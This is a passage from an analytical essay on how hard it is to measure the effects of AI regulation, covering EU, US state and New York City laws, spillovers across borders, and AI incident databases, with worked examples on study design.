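Studies of the AI Act itself have even less data. Ion's own analysis, a master's thesis, compared AI adoption in only two countries, France and the UK, and estimated that the Act reduced it by 35 percentage points (p = 0.089). But the estimate was positive before she added control variables, and the estimated reduction is more than twice the share of British businesses that used AI in September 2024 (15%).

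Graham and Nur Akcan (2026), in *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access*, studied AI-enabled medical devices, one of the areas where critics expected the Act to do the most damage. They examined six years of data on device approvals, patent filings and venture funding for health start-ups for changes after the Act's announcement. They found no sustained, statistically significant change except in the OECD data, where average values differed between EU and non-EU countries. They concluded that the announcement had not led to significant changes in the number of approved devices.

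As in the Swedish studies, a result that is not statistically significant doesn't show that the effect was small. The estimated 13% fall in deals by EU investors after the GDPR was not significant either, but a fall of that size would be substantial. To show that an effect is small, researchers have to decide beforehand what size would matter, say a 5% drop in approvals, and then show that their confidence interval excludes a drop that large. A few years of approvals in a small industry will rarely produce an interval that narrow.

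The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which tightened the requirements for all medical devices, began to apply in May 2021, a month after the Commission proposed the AI Act. A before-and-after comparison around the proposal would therefore count the regulation's effects as effects of the AI Act. If companies rushed devices to market under the old rules, this could also hide a later slowdown.

The result is plausible within its limits, since manufacturers had little reason to change their plans in 2021 for requirements that lawmakers were still negotiating. AI systems covered by the EU's medical device rules now have until 2 August 2028 to meet the high-risk requirements, according to Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026). Unlike machinery makers, device companies did not get an exemption from having to follow both sets of rules, so any slowdown from the overlap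 may not show up in approvals until around that date.

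## American states with and without AI laws

American states differ from one another far less than Europe differs from America. They share federal law, a currency and a national market, and their companies can raise money from the same investors. There are also 50 of them, and those with AI laws passed them at different times, so a researcher doesn't have to rely on a single treated place, as the studies of Italy's ChatGPT ban did.

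States still differ in wealth and politics, and both are correlated with AI legislation. In *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) found that legislators in younger, richer and Democratic-leaning states were the most active in introducing AI bills between January 2023 and October 2025, and those in older, poorer and Republican-leaning states the least. Richer states also use more AI. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) finds that a state with 1% more output per person has about 1.8% more use of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, relative to its working-age population. States with AI laws could therefore have higher AI use than other states even if the laws reduced it.

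The political pattern is weaker for laws than for bills. New York, New Jersey and California have introduced the most bills, but Texas, Maryland and Georgia have passed the most laws over the past five years, according to UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports that by July 2026, 61% of the states under full Republican control had enacted an AI law that year, against 69% of those under full Democratic control. The UC Davis researchers also found, in preliminary results, that a state is more likely to legislate when its neighbours have, so the 50 states provide fewer than 50 independent cases, as with lockdowns.

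States without an AI law are also hard to find. Brennen counts 46 states that enacted at least one in 2025 alone. Many of these laws may restrict nothing. Langehennig and Roney (2026), in *Regulate, Promote, or Study?*, classified 3,124 state AI bills and found that a quarter were purely procedural, setting up task forces or ordering studies. A useful comparison has to name one kind of law and one outcome that the law could change. Investment is a poor choice of outcome because the comparison would mostly be between California and everyone else. Fox (2026), in *Is California a Harbinger of the AI Job Disruption?*, reports that California companies received 60% of American venture capital in 2025 and 85% in the first quarter of 2026.

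### AI content in election campaigns

Election laws look more promising. Between 2019 and 2025, 26 states passed laws on deceptive AI-generated content in elections. Texas and Minnesota prohibit it, and the other 24 require a label. In *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber of the University of Washington examined whether candidates in these states used less AI. They collected campaign websites, emails and posts on X from 12,977 candidates who ran between 2023 and 2025.

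They measured AI use with Pangram, a commercial detection program that scored each text from 0 (no AI assistance) to 1 (entirely AI-generated), and an OpenAI model that judged whether each image was AI-generated. Each candidate's overall score is an average of these results, weighted by the shares of text and images in the material. In 2024 the average score of candidates for the US House of Representatives was 0.062.

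To estimate the effect of the laws, they used a regression with two-way fixed effects, which extends difference-in-differences to many places that adopt a policy at different times:

$$Y_{ist} = \alpha_s + \gamma_t + \beta L_{ist} + \delta X_{ist} + \varepsilon_{ist}$$

$Y_{ist}$ is the AI score of candidate $i$ in state $s$ and year $t$. The constant $\alpha_s$ absorbs everything about a state that stays the same, such as its political culture, and $\gamma_t$ absorbs changes that affect all states in a given year. $L$ is 1 if the state's law was in force on election day and 0 otherwise, $X$ stands for characteristics such as party and funding, and $\varepsilon$ is what remains unexplained. The estimate of interest, $\beta$, depends on the 14 states whose legal status changed during the study. Texas has had its law since 2019, so the study cannot estimate the effect of that law.

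| Candidates | Number | Estimated difference in AI score under a law | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal | 817 | −0.035 | −0.064 to −0.005 |
| State | 6,205 | −0.026 | −0.076 to 0.024 |
| Municipal | 144 | +0.010 | −0.061 to 0.081 |
| All | 7,175 | −0.018 | −0.059 to 0.023 |

(The table covers only candidates with material that the software could score, which excludes about 45% of the total.)

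Gueorguieva and colleagues describe these results differently in the abstract and the introduction. In the abstract, they write that candidates in states with such laws "do not produce measurably less" AI content than others. In the introduction, they write that these candidates use "modestly less" in federal races, with no such association in state and municipal ones. The first statement is about the bottom row of the table and the second is mostly about the top row. A reader who saw only the first could conclude that the laws had failed, while one who saw only the second could conclude that they had worked a little. Gueorguieva and colleagues caution that the differences are not evidence that the laws changed anyone's behaviour.

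A fall of 0.035 is more than half of the average House candidate's score, which is too large to call modest. It is a fall in the score itself, not a fall of about 3.5%, as the paper's description of its units as roughly proportional differences would imply. The mathematical transformation applied to the scores barely changes numbers this small, and the estimate is still −0.035 without it. The estimate for all candidates is too uncertain to call essentially zero, as the paper does, because its interval runs from eliminating nearly all AI content to raising it by about 40%. The study could not have detected a moderate effect in either direction.

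### Two candidates in Utah

The federal estimate is weaker than its interval suggests, because all but 18 of the 956 federal candidates in the dataset ran in 2024. Candidates who run in the same state on the same day face the same law, so the state's constant $\alpha_s$ absorbs any effect the law had on them. Only the special elections of 2023 and 2025, which filled vacant House seats, can make it possible to compare a state before and after its law took effect.

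The 2023 special elections were in Virginia, Rhode Island and Utah, and only Utah had a law by November 2024. The 2025 special elections were in states whose status had not changed since November 2024. The federal estimate therefore seems to depend on Utah alone, where two candidates ran without a law in November 2023 and others ran with one a year later. Virginia and Rhode Island, with four candidates in 2023, are the comparison for what would have happened in Utah without a law.

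One of the study's robustness checks fits this reading. Gueorguieva and colleagues had a second record of which candidates were subject to a law, and it differed from the first for only 0.2% of them. Using it changed the federal estimate from −0.035 to −0.063, so the estimate depends on very few people.

State races offer more variation over time, though 87% of the legislative seats in the study were also contested in 2024. They also raise a problem that Roth and colleagues describe in their review of difference-in-differences. When places adopt a policy at different times, the regression partly compares later adopters with earlier ones. Suppose a law reduces AI content by 1 point in its first year and by a total of 3 points from its second year on, and that one state adopts it in 2024 and another in 2025. From 2024 to 2025, AI content falls by 1 point in the late adopter and by 2 points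 in the early one, so comparing them makes the second law appear to have raised AI content by 1 point.

The study also contains estimates with the opposite sign. In a separate regression, which partly compares states with each other instead of only with their own past, labelling laws were associated with 5.7% more AI content among candidates and bans with 14.8% more. The laws are unlikely to have encouraged campaigns to use AI. States with more AI content may be more likely to pass laws about it, and the figure for bans depends on only two states.

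### What the laws cover and what the software detects

Even a precise estimate would not show whether the laws worked, because the study counts campaigns' use of AI whether or not it is deceptive. Of the 26 laws, 17 explicitly cover only deceptive content, such as a fake recording of an opponent, and many apply only in the last 30 to 120 days before an election. A volunteer who uses ChatGPT to draft the candidate's biography isn't breaking any of those 17 laws, but the software counts the biography. The software was not run on videos, where many of the most damaging fakes would appear. The laws also bind outside groups and members of the public, while the study covers only what campaigns published themselves.

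Suppose 6% of campaign content is AI-generated, 1% of this is deceptive, and a law eliminates all of the deceptive part. Total AI content falls from 6% to 5.94%, or by 0.0006 on the study's scale. The standard error of the estimate for all candidates is about 0.021, 35 times as large, so the study could not detect the law's effect even though the law achieved everything its sponsors wanted.

The opposite error is possible too. If cautious campaigns stopped using AI for harmless biographies while anonymous accounts kept posting faked videos, the study would show a large effect even though the law had not stopped the fakes.

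Gueorguieva and colleagues acknowledge that the laws are narrow. They studied all AI content because a law might change how campaigns use AI even where it doesn't apply. The hypothesis and the test are both reasonable, but they concern a side effect of the laws.

The amount of AI content is an especially odd measure for the 24 labelling laws, since a campaign can comply by adding a label and changing nothing else. The researchers found no labels on 505 X posts whose images the software had flagged as AI-generated, and only one campaign website that disclosed AI use. But they didn't judge which of this material was deceptive, so they couldn't tell whether any campaign had broken the law. A direct test would need people to judge which items in a sample of campaign material, including videos and advertisements by outside groups, were deceptive, and to record how many of those had a label before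 and after each law.

### New York City's hiring law

A law can also have little effect because few people comply with it. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers who use certain software in hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and notify candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because employers have a lot of discretion to decide whether their software falls under it. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) looked for every public audit up to early November 2024 and found 116.

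The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, between July 2023 and June 2025. In the audit, published in December 2025, the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt give a fuller account in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They work for a consultancy that sells bias audits and so benefits from stricter enforcement. The comptroller's staff made test complaints to the city's 311 telephone line, and most never reached the department that enforces the law. One caller was told to complain to the employer. The department reviewed 32 companies and found hardly any non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff identified 17 potential violations.

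The department replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it lacked the resources to do more than respond to complaints. It agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to investigate all 17 potential violations, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to study why it received so few complaints. If a researcher used the number of complaints to measure unfair hiring, the result would depend as much on how well the telephone complaint line worked as on what employers did.

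If a bias audit led an employer to make 20% fewer unfair rejections, and 5% of employers commissioned one (about the share that the students found), unfair rejections in the city would fall by about 1%. A comparison with Philadelphia or Boston would find almost no effect. That would be roughly correct for New York's regime, including its enforcement, but it would be wrong to conclude that bias audits don't work.

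A weakly enforced law can still change what employers do. Some New York employers stopped using hiring software even though nobody was enforcing the law, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*. An employer that drops the software no longer needs an audit, so counting published audits would not capture this effect.

### Colorado's act of 2024

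Colorado's first AI act was never enforced. It would have required companies that make or use AI for important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans or housing, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and to carry out regular impact assessments. The legislature had already postponed its start from February to June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, and the US Department of Justice joined the lawsuit in April 2026 (O'Melveny, *State AI Regulatory Landscape Continues to Evolve with Passage of New Laws*, 2026). On 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). The governor signed a narrower replacement on 14 May, and the original act will not take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

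The new law requires companies to tell people when AI plays a part in such a decision. If the decision goes against them, the company must also explain the AI's role and let them ask for human review. These duties begin in January 2027, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Until 2030 the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation, if it can be fixed, before taking action. The attorney general's office has also said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust, according to Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby.

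A dataset that dates laws from the governor's signature would list Colorado as having a comprehensive AI law from May 2024. But companies never had to carry out the law's duties, so finding no change in jobs or investment in 2025 would not show that those duties had little economic cost.

AI hiring laws also differ in what they require, so they can't be treated as a single treatment. O'Melveny notes that Connecticut's new law requires notices to job applicants but, unlike Colorado's, gives them no right to human review. Illinois bans uses of AI that result in discrimination, and New York City requires audits. An average effect across the four laws would not describe any of them.

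### Forty thousand jobs

The 2024 act never applied, but people cite a specific estimate of the job losses it would have caused. In August 2025 the Common Sense Institute (2025), a Colorado think tank, estimated that the act would lead to roughly 40,000 lost jobs in 2030 in six industries, including finance, health care and education. In November Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber, cited the figure to argue for a single federal standard.

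The institute did not observe any of these losses. It assumed that the act would raise production costs by 1% in the six industries, and entered that assumption into a commercial model of the regional economy called REMI. The model calculates how higher costs affect prices, investment and employment, and compares the result with a forecast in which costs don't rise. Broadly,

$$\text{jobs lost} \approx \text{assumed cost increase} \times \text{jobs the model removes for each 1\% of cost}$$

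If the institute had assumed an increase of 0.1%, it would have estimated about 4,000 lost jobs. In a model like this, higher costs eventually mean fewer jobs, so the assumption determined the direction of the result as well as its size. The "lost" jobs are a shortfall from a forecast, so employment in Colorado could grow every year even while the model showed a loss.

The institute calls 1% "highly conservative", but its other figures give reason to doubt this. It estimated that the act would add $99.4 million a year to employers' human-resources costs, which in its model led to 1,480 fewer jobs in 2030. At that ratio, a loss of 40,000 jobs corresponds to compliance costs of about $2.7 billion a year. Crenshaw and Richards put the cost of California's new rules on algorithms at over half a billion dollars, in an economy about seven times the size of Colorado's. The two sets of rules differ,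 so the comparison is only a rough check.

The Common Sense Institute based a second figure, 30,359 fewer jobs in the technology sector, on the study by Jia, Jin and Wagman of European venture capital after the GDPR. The institute first assumed that Colorado's growth in venture investment would shrink by 17%, the smallest fall it took from that study, and the model estimated 328 fewer jobs. Using the study's estimate that the average deal raised 39.6% less money, the model estimated 764. The estimate rose to 30,359 when the institute cut the technology sector's contribution to the growth of the whole state economy by about 40%. The European study provides no basis for this last step, since it measured venture deals relative to America in the first year of a different law.

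The Chamber applied the method to the whole country. It calculated a loss of 92,000 jobs if similar laws everywhere slowed small businesses' investment in AI by 0.17%, and of up to 713,000 if productivity fell by 1%. Colorado has less than 2% of the country's population, so scaling the institute's Colorado estimate of 40,000 by population would give more than two million. The estimates differ by a factor of more than 20 because their inputs differ.

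The Common Sense Institute assumed the 1% fall in productivity, which Crenshaw and Richards say it "projects". It took the figure from a Florida study by the James Madison Institute, which had also assumed it. The Common Sense Institute explains that the 1% represents missed growth, and compares it with forecasts that AI will add between 0.1% and 1.5% to productivity growth. Assuming 1% therefore means assuming that the law would cancel most of the gain that many forecasters expect from AI. In the same model, lower productivity at first increases employment, because companies need more workers to produce the same amount.

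The sponsors had reason to use a model, since legislators have to decide before a law applies, when there are no effects to measure. The institute also openly stated its assumptions and the lack of data behind them. Compliance costs money, and the fall in American investment in Europe after the GDPR suggests that rules on data can deter investors. Crenshaw and Richards also argue that national companies follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, so one state's rules raise costs in others. They cite a survey in which a third of small-business owners said they would scale back their use of AI if they had to comply with rules like Colorado's. Such answers are weak evidence of what owners would actually do, but they at least come from businesses.

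Opponents of the act could also fairly complain that officials had offered no better numbers. In October 2026 Crenshaw objected that Colorado's Department of Law had published no quantitative analysis of what its draft rules for the new law would cost, and asked for one. Such an analysis could replace the assumed 1% with an estimate based on actual tasks and wages. No one can now check whether the 40,000 figure was right, because the act it describes will never apply.

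## Rules whose effects cross borders

Crenshaw and Richards objected to Colorado's act partly because national companies tend to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. If companies do this, comparing Colorado with Utah will not show what the rules cost, because people in Utah get the same redesigned product.

The Brussels effect is Bradford's term for the tendency of EU rules to become the norm elsewhere. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) describes two forms. In one, companies adopt the EU standard for all their customers, because a product that meets it is acceptable in every market. In the other, legislatures outside the EU copy the law. The first form occurs only if companies can't easily leave the European market or cheaply make a separate version for it. Crum doubts that the AI Act will have as much influence abroad as the GDPR did, because the Act is vaguer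 and leaves more undecided.

### A partly treated comparison

The size of the resulting bias is easy to derive. Suppose that without the rule the outcome would change by $g$ everywhere. The rule changes it by a further $\tau$ among regulated firms and by a share $s$ of that among firms in the comparison country. Difference-in-differences then gives

$$(g + \tau) - (g + s\tau) = (1 - s)\,\tau$$

In the invented example of Arland and Belland, use of AI rose by 10 points in Arland, which had a law, and by 15 in Belland, which didn't, so the law appeared to lower use in Arland by 5 points. Suppose Belland's firms sell a lot in Arland, and the law therefore lowered use in Belland by half as much as in Arland. Then $s$ is 0.5 and the law's true effect on Arland is −10 points, because both countries would have gained 20 points without it. If Belland's firms had followed Arland's law completely,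 the estimate would have been zero however large the law's effect.

The bias hides benefits as well as costs. A law that halved discrimination by hiring software worldwide would appear to have no effect in a comparison between countries.

The outcome data are not enough to estimate $s$, because Belland's 15-point gain could be a trend of 15 with no spillover, or a trend of 20 minus a spillover of 5. Comparing Belland's firms that sell in Arland with those that don't can help, but exporters tend to be larger and may have taken up AI faster anyway. Even with a good guess at $s$, correcting for spillover increases the standard error. If the estimate of −5 has a standard error of 2, dividing both by $1 - s$ gives −10 with a standard error of 4 when $s$ is 0.5, and −25 with a standard error of 10 when $s$ is 0.8.

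There is direct evidence that the GDPR had such spillovers. In *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (2022), Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the law took effect to six months after. Websites substantially reduced their contact with outside technology providers, even websites that the GDPR did not legally bind. Some of this reduction could be $g$ instead of $s\tau$, for example if a large provider changed its service for everyone that year. But if American start-ups also cut back on data because of the GDPR, and lost investors as a result, the 26% relative fall in European venture deals understates the law's effect.

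When legislatures copy a law, they cause a different problem, because their countries drop out of the donor pool. South Korea made up 19% of the synthetic EU that Tomić and Dragičević built for the AI Act. Its own AI Basic Act took effect in 2026, so a repeat of their study with data from that year could not count it as a country without a comprehensive AI law. So far, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank, hardly any governments have copied the AI Act, and Canada and Brazil are the major economies that have come closest to its approach.

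### Projects that move

Rules can also push activity across a border, which biases the comparison in the opposite direction. Suppose Arland and Belland each have 100 AI projects, and a law in Arland causes ten of its projects to move to Belland. Arland now has 90 and Belland 110, so the gap is 20, twice Arland's loss, while the total is unchanged. In the formula, $s = -1$ because Belland changes by as much as Arland but in the other direction, so the estimate is $2\tau$.

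If four of the ten projects had closed and six had moved, the gap would be 16, but Arland would have lost 10 projects and the world 4. The comparison gives only the gap, though a finance minister in Arland might care most about Arland's loss, and someone who wants the research to happen at all would care about the world's.

Relocation distorts the estimate less when the comparison country is much larger and the analyst works in percentages. If the ten projects move from a country with 100 to one with 1,000, the first country's total falls by 10% and the second's rises by 1%, so the estimate is 11 points instead of 20. The venture deals after the GDPR are closer to this case. American investors' monthly deals fell from around 80 to 50 in Europe and rose from around 200 to 350 in America. If all 30 lost deals had moved to American ventures, America would have had 320 without them, and the relative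 fall in Europe would be 61% instead of 64%. Double counting therefore explains very little of the fall.

Both biases can occur at once, and although they work in opposite directions, they won't necessarily cancel out. Some American companies may adopt European rules at home while others gain investment that Europe has lost.

### Companies that cite the AI Act

The most quoted evidence for a Brussels effect in AI is the Thomson Reuters Foundation's analysis of what 2,973 companies disclose about AI. Hajdari reports in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* that 13% of them have a formal AI governance framework, that 53% of those cite the AI Act, and that 47% of the companies citing it are headquartered outside the EU.

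That last figure should be compared with a base rate, the share of all companies in the sample that are outside the EU. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), which uses the same data, lists 676 of 2,972 companies in Europe, with the UK counted separately. At least 77% of the sample is therefore outside the EU. If location made no difference, at least 77% of the citing companies would be outside the EU too.

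| | Companies in the sample | Companies citing the AI Act (approximate) | Share citing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe without the UK, treated as the EU | 676 | 109 | 16% |
| Everywhere else | 2,296 | 96 | 4% |

EU companies are about four times as likely to cite the Act as companies elsewhere, and about 96% of companies outside the EU do not cite it. The true difference is slightly larger, because some of the 676 companies are Swiss or Norwegian. The numbers of citing companies are calculated from the published percentages.

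The 47% also depends on the Foundation's sample, which it weighted by industry and by a target mix of developed and emerging markets. If the number of EU companies in the sample had been only 300 and every company had behaved the same, about two-thirds of the citing companies would have been outside the EU. The 28% that Hajdari gives as the "citation rate" of Asian firms must be Asia's share of the citing companies outside the EU, which makes about 27 companies, or 2% of the Asian companies in the sample. A 28% rate among the 1,279 Asian companies would mean about 360 citing companies, more than the total worldwide.

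Hajdari also writes that nearly half of the citing companies have no legal obligation to follow the Act. That can't be determined from where a company is headquartered, because the Act covers any company whose systems people use in the EU. An American firm that cites the Act may be describing its legal duties in Europe. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* separates this legal reach from voluntary adoption, and only voluntary adoption is evidence that companies are spreading the rules beyond what the law requires.

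Citing the Act also isn't evidence of compliance. A company can mention the Act without changing any product, or follow it without mentioning it. The Foundation used a language model to record what companies stated explicitly in their annual reports, web pages and policies, and staff checked at least 10% of the sample. Even among the companies most engaged with the Act, fewer than one in four assess whether their AI could harm employees' rights.

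Estimating $s$ requires knowing what changed for people outside Europe. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion piece that welcomes the Foundation's findings, concedes that some American firms responded to earlier EU laws by redesigning only their European services. A company that did the same with the AI Act could cite the Act prominently without changing anything for its American customers, and $s$ would be zero for them. A researcher could check, at 50 of the companies that cite the Act, whether a job applicant in Ohio gets the same notices and human review as one in Lyon.

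### Products that reach Europe late

A company that withholds a product from Europe is treating the European market as separable, the reverse of the Brussels effect. Such cases are common, and TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* lists several up to April 2025. Meta released its Llama 4 models everywhere except Europe, and its chatbots reached WhatsApp and Instagram users in the EU 18 months after those in the US. Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers above search results, arrived in the EU nine months late and at first in only eight member states. The same EU laws apply in all 27, so they can't alone explain why the other 19 waited longer. Language and differences between national regulators are more likely reasons.

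The companies have blamed different laws. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) linked Apple's delays to the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's competition law for large platforms. It linked OpenAI's to the AI Act and Meta's to the GDPR. None of the AI Act's duties applied when the firm was writing in November 2024, so if the Act caused OpenAI's delay, it did so because the company anticipated those duties.

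Britain is a rough test because it has the GDPR's rules but not the DMA or the AI Act. OpenAI's video generator Sora was unavailable in both the EU and the UK in January 2025 (Fortune, 2025). The AI Act could explain the delay in Britain only if OpenAI was treating Europe as a single region, which is possible. That would be a spillover, and the gap GovAI found between EU and UK delays would then understate the effect of the EU's regime.

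Responsibility can be hard to assign even when everyone agrees which law is involved, as in the Apple case. In June 2026 Apple announced that its new assistant, Siri AI, would not be available on iPhones and iPads in the EU. It gave no release date (Stan, 2026, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*). According to Chan (2026), in *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*, Apple said that the Commission's reading of the DMA would force it to give rival assistants direct access to users' data without adequate protections, and that the Commission had rejected its plan for an 18-month gradual rollout. A Commission spokesman replied that "absolutely nothing in the DMA prohibits Apple from introducing new products", and that Apple had merely asked for an exemption.

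Both accounts can be true. Apple could have launched the assistant by opening the iPhone to competitors on equal terms, and it would probably have launched it without the DMA. The law's effect on the release date is the delay compared with a Europe without the DMA, regardless of who is to blame. Whether the delay was worth it depends on how much Europeans would gain from a choice of assistants, which a count of missing products doesn't measure.

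Companies also have reasons to exaggerate how much regulation delays their releases. CEPA reports that many European policymakers suspect them of slowing releases to make a political point, while the companies say they are being prudent. GovAI used public sources to decide why each model was late, and these sources inevitably include the companies' own explanations.

The timing of the delays is harder to manipulate. GovAI found that delays became less common over the years, and that no publicly released model reached the EU or the UK late in the first five months of 2026. If the AI Act had been the main obstacle, delays should have increased once its duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025. The decline fits GovAI's view that data protection was the main regulatory barrier and that regulators gradually clarified it. Arnal, in *AI at Risk in the EU* (2025), likewise blames the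 way national authorities implement the GDPR, with contradictory interpretations across countries, more than the regulation itself. But GovAI's data cover only language models, not products like Siri, and stop before the Commission could enforce the general-purpose duties.

A late release can also affect some users and not others. Claude 3 Opus, which led one capability ranking at the time, reached Anthropic's web app in the EU 71 days after its American release, but developers in both places could build on it from the same day. A study of European programmers might therefore find no effect from the delay, even if a study of ordinary users found a large one.

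American rules can restrict Europeans' access too. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered the suspension of Anthropic's model Fable 5 within days of its release. GovAI suggests that such controls may now be a bigger barrier to European access than regulation. A researcher who counted models missing from Europe without recording why they were missing would attribute the effect of an American policy to EU regulation.

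Spillovers affect surveys as well. In the trade-group survey of small technology companies that Semafor reported, nearly 60% of European firms and 44% of American ones said regulation had delayed their products. The gap is about 16 points, much less than the headline figure. But some of the American firms may have been waiting on European rules because they sell in Europe, in which case the gap understates the effect of those rules.

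### Nine developers and several regimes

How carefully the leading developers handle dangerous capabilities matters greatly to AI regulators, but it is hard to compare by country. For an index by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, seven experts graded nine companies on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). The last column shows which companies the European Commission lists as signatories to its code of practice, a voluntary way for makers of general-purpose models to show that they comply with the AI Act.

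| Company | Home | Score | On the EU code's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | UK, American owner | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | No |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | US | 0.65 | Safety chapter only |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | Yes |

The institute calls it a "European dissonance" that the EU leads in regulating AI safety while its top AI company, Mistral, came last in the ranking. One firm is too little evidence to conclude that strict rules produce unsafe companies. If location had no effect on the ranking, Mistral would still have a one in nine chance of coming last. Counting Google DeepMind, which is based in London, as European would raise Europe's average from 0.33 to 1.17. The five American-owned companies' scores range from 0.65 to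 2.66, a wider spread than the gap between their average of 1.78 and Mistral's 0.33.

The companies also share much of their regulation. Anthropic and Mistral, at opposite ends of the table, both signed the EU's code, and both sell in Europe and America. The score also partly measures regulation, because signing the code is one of the index's 37 indicators, and the institute says the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect their country's rules. A study that used these scores to estimate the effect of regulation would therefore count some of the regulation as both cause and outcome.

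Some practices that laws now require are also older than the laws. Several developers publish frontier safety policies, which set out how they will test models for dangerous abilities and what they will do if they find any. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* dates the first to September 2023, almost a year before the AI Act entered into force. It lists twelve developers that have since published one, none of them based in the EU.

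These voluntary policies are a confounder if they make laws easier to pass, since legislators can more readily require what the largest companies already do. Suppose one country has six developers, five of which already publish a policy, and it passes a law that requires the sixth to publish one too. Another country has three developers, no law and no policies. After the law, 100% of developers in the first country have a policy, against 0% in the second, but the law raised the first country's share by only 17 percentage points. Even 17 points overstates the law's effect if the sixth developer would soon have followed the others, as many people stayed at home in March 2020 before any order. It understates the effect if the first five published their policies partly because they expected a law.

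Companies probably did respond to rules they expected. The Future of Life Institute reports that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. It also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models came close to certain danger thresholds, and that some of them made a pause depend on what competitors do. A count of published frameworks would therefore show progress even as some of the promises in them became weaker. When a developer's pledge depends on its competitors, a rule that binds one of them can also change how that developer behaves, so it is no longer an untreated comparison.

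### One framework for fifty states

Comparisons of American states' rules for the most advanced models face the same difficulty. California passed a law in 2025 that requires large developers to disclose how they assess and manage severe risks, and New York then amended its own law to match it closely. Illinois became the third state with such a law in 2026 and added compulsory outside audits from 2028. Engine, an advocacy group for start-ups, reports in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill after opposing similar ones, and that OpenAI described the process as a kind of "reverse federalism" in which a few large states set the standard for the country.

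A developer publishes one safety framework, which people in Texas can read as easily as people in California. An audit it commissions for Illinois will cover the same model it sells in Ohio. For these laws $s$ is close to 1, so a comparison between states would find almost no difference even if the laws had transformed the industry. A study would have to compare companies instead, for instance developers just above and just below the size at which California's law applies, before and after the law took effect. With so few developers of that size, it could detect only a very large change.

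Rules about how a product treats its users are easier to apply in one state at a time. Washington now requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are not human and to respond when someone mentions self-harm. A company can turn these features on only for users in Washington, so a neighbouring state without the law could serve as a comparison if the researcher first checks that the company hasn't turned them on there too.

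## Counting AI incidents country by country

Investment, patents and release dates mostly measure the possible downsides of AI rules. Legislators passed many of those rules to prevent harm, so a more direct test would be whether stricter jurisdictions have fewer harmful incidents. Two public collections record AI incidents from around the world, and several new laws require companies to report them, but neither the collections nor the required reports yet provide counts that are comparable between countries.

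### Two collections of published reports

Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near harms from AI, and the site encourages people to submit when in doubt. Editors accept or reject each report under a set of rules that grows as new kinds of case come up. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes a backlog of submissions that did not meet the criteria, two years after the public launch. Finding out when a harm first occurred and who developed the system can take editors a long time, so the database processes submissions with full details before bare links. A case that an enthusiast in Boston writes up in full will probably get in sooner than a link to a Bulgarian newspaper. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) puts the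 collection at more than 750 incidents.

The OECD's monitor draws on news articles. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then sort the events that concern AI, about 1,000 a day, into incidents (actual harm), hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and everything else. Another model uses three of the articles to fill in details such as the country. The OECD gives two different figures for the resulting number of incidents and hazards, around 10 a day and 30 a day. Even at 10 a day, the monitor adds as many entries in eleven weeks as the AI Incident Database held in 2024.

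Both collections depend on somebody having published an account, usually a journalist. Suppose each newspaper in a country has a 2.2% chance of covering any given incident. With $n$ newspapers, the share of incidents that at least one of them covers is

$$1 - (1 - 0.022)^n$$

This is about 20% in a country with 10 newspapers and 59% in a country with 40. Language widens the gap because a story in English reaches more people who might submit it and is more likely to appear in the international outlets that the OECD's monitor uses.

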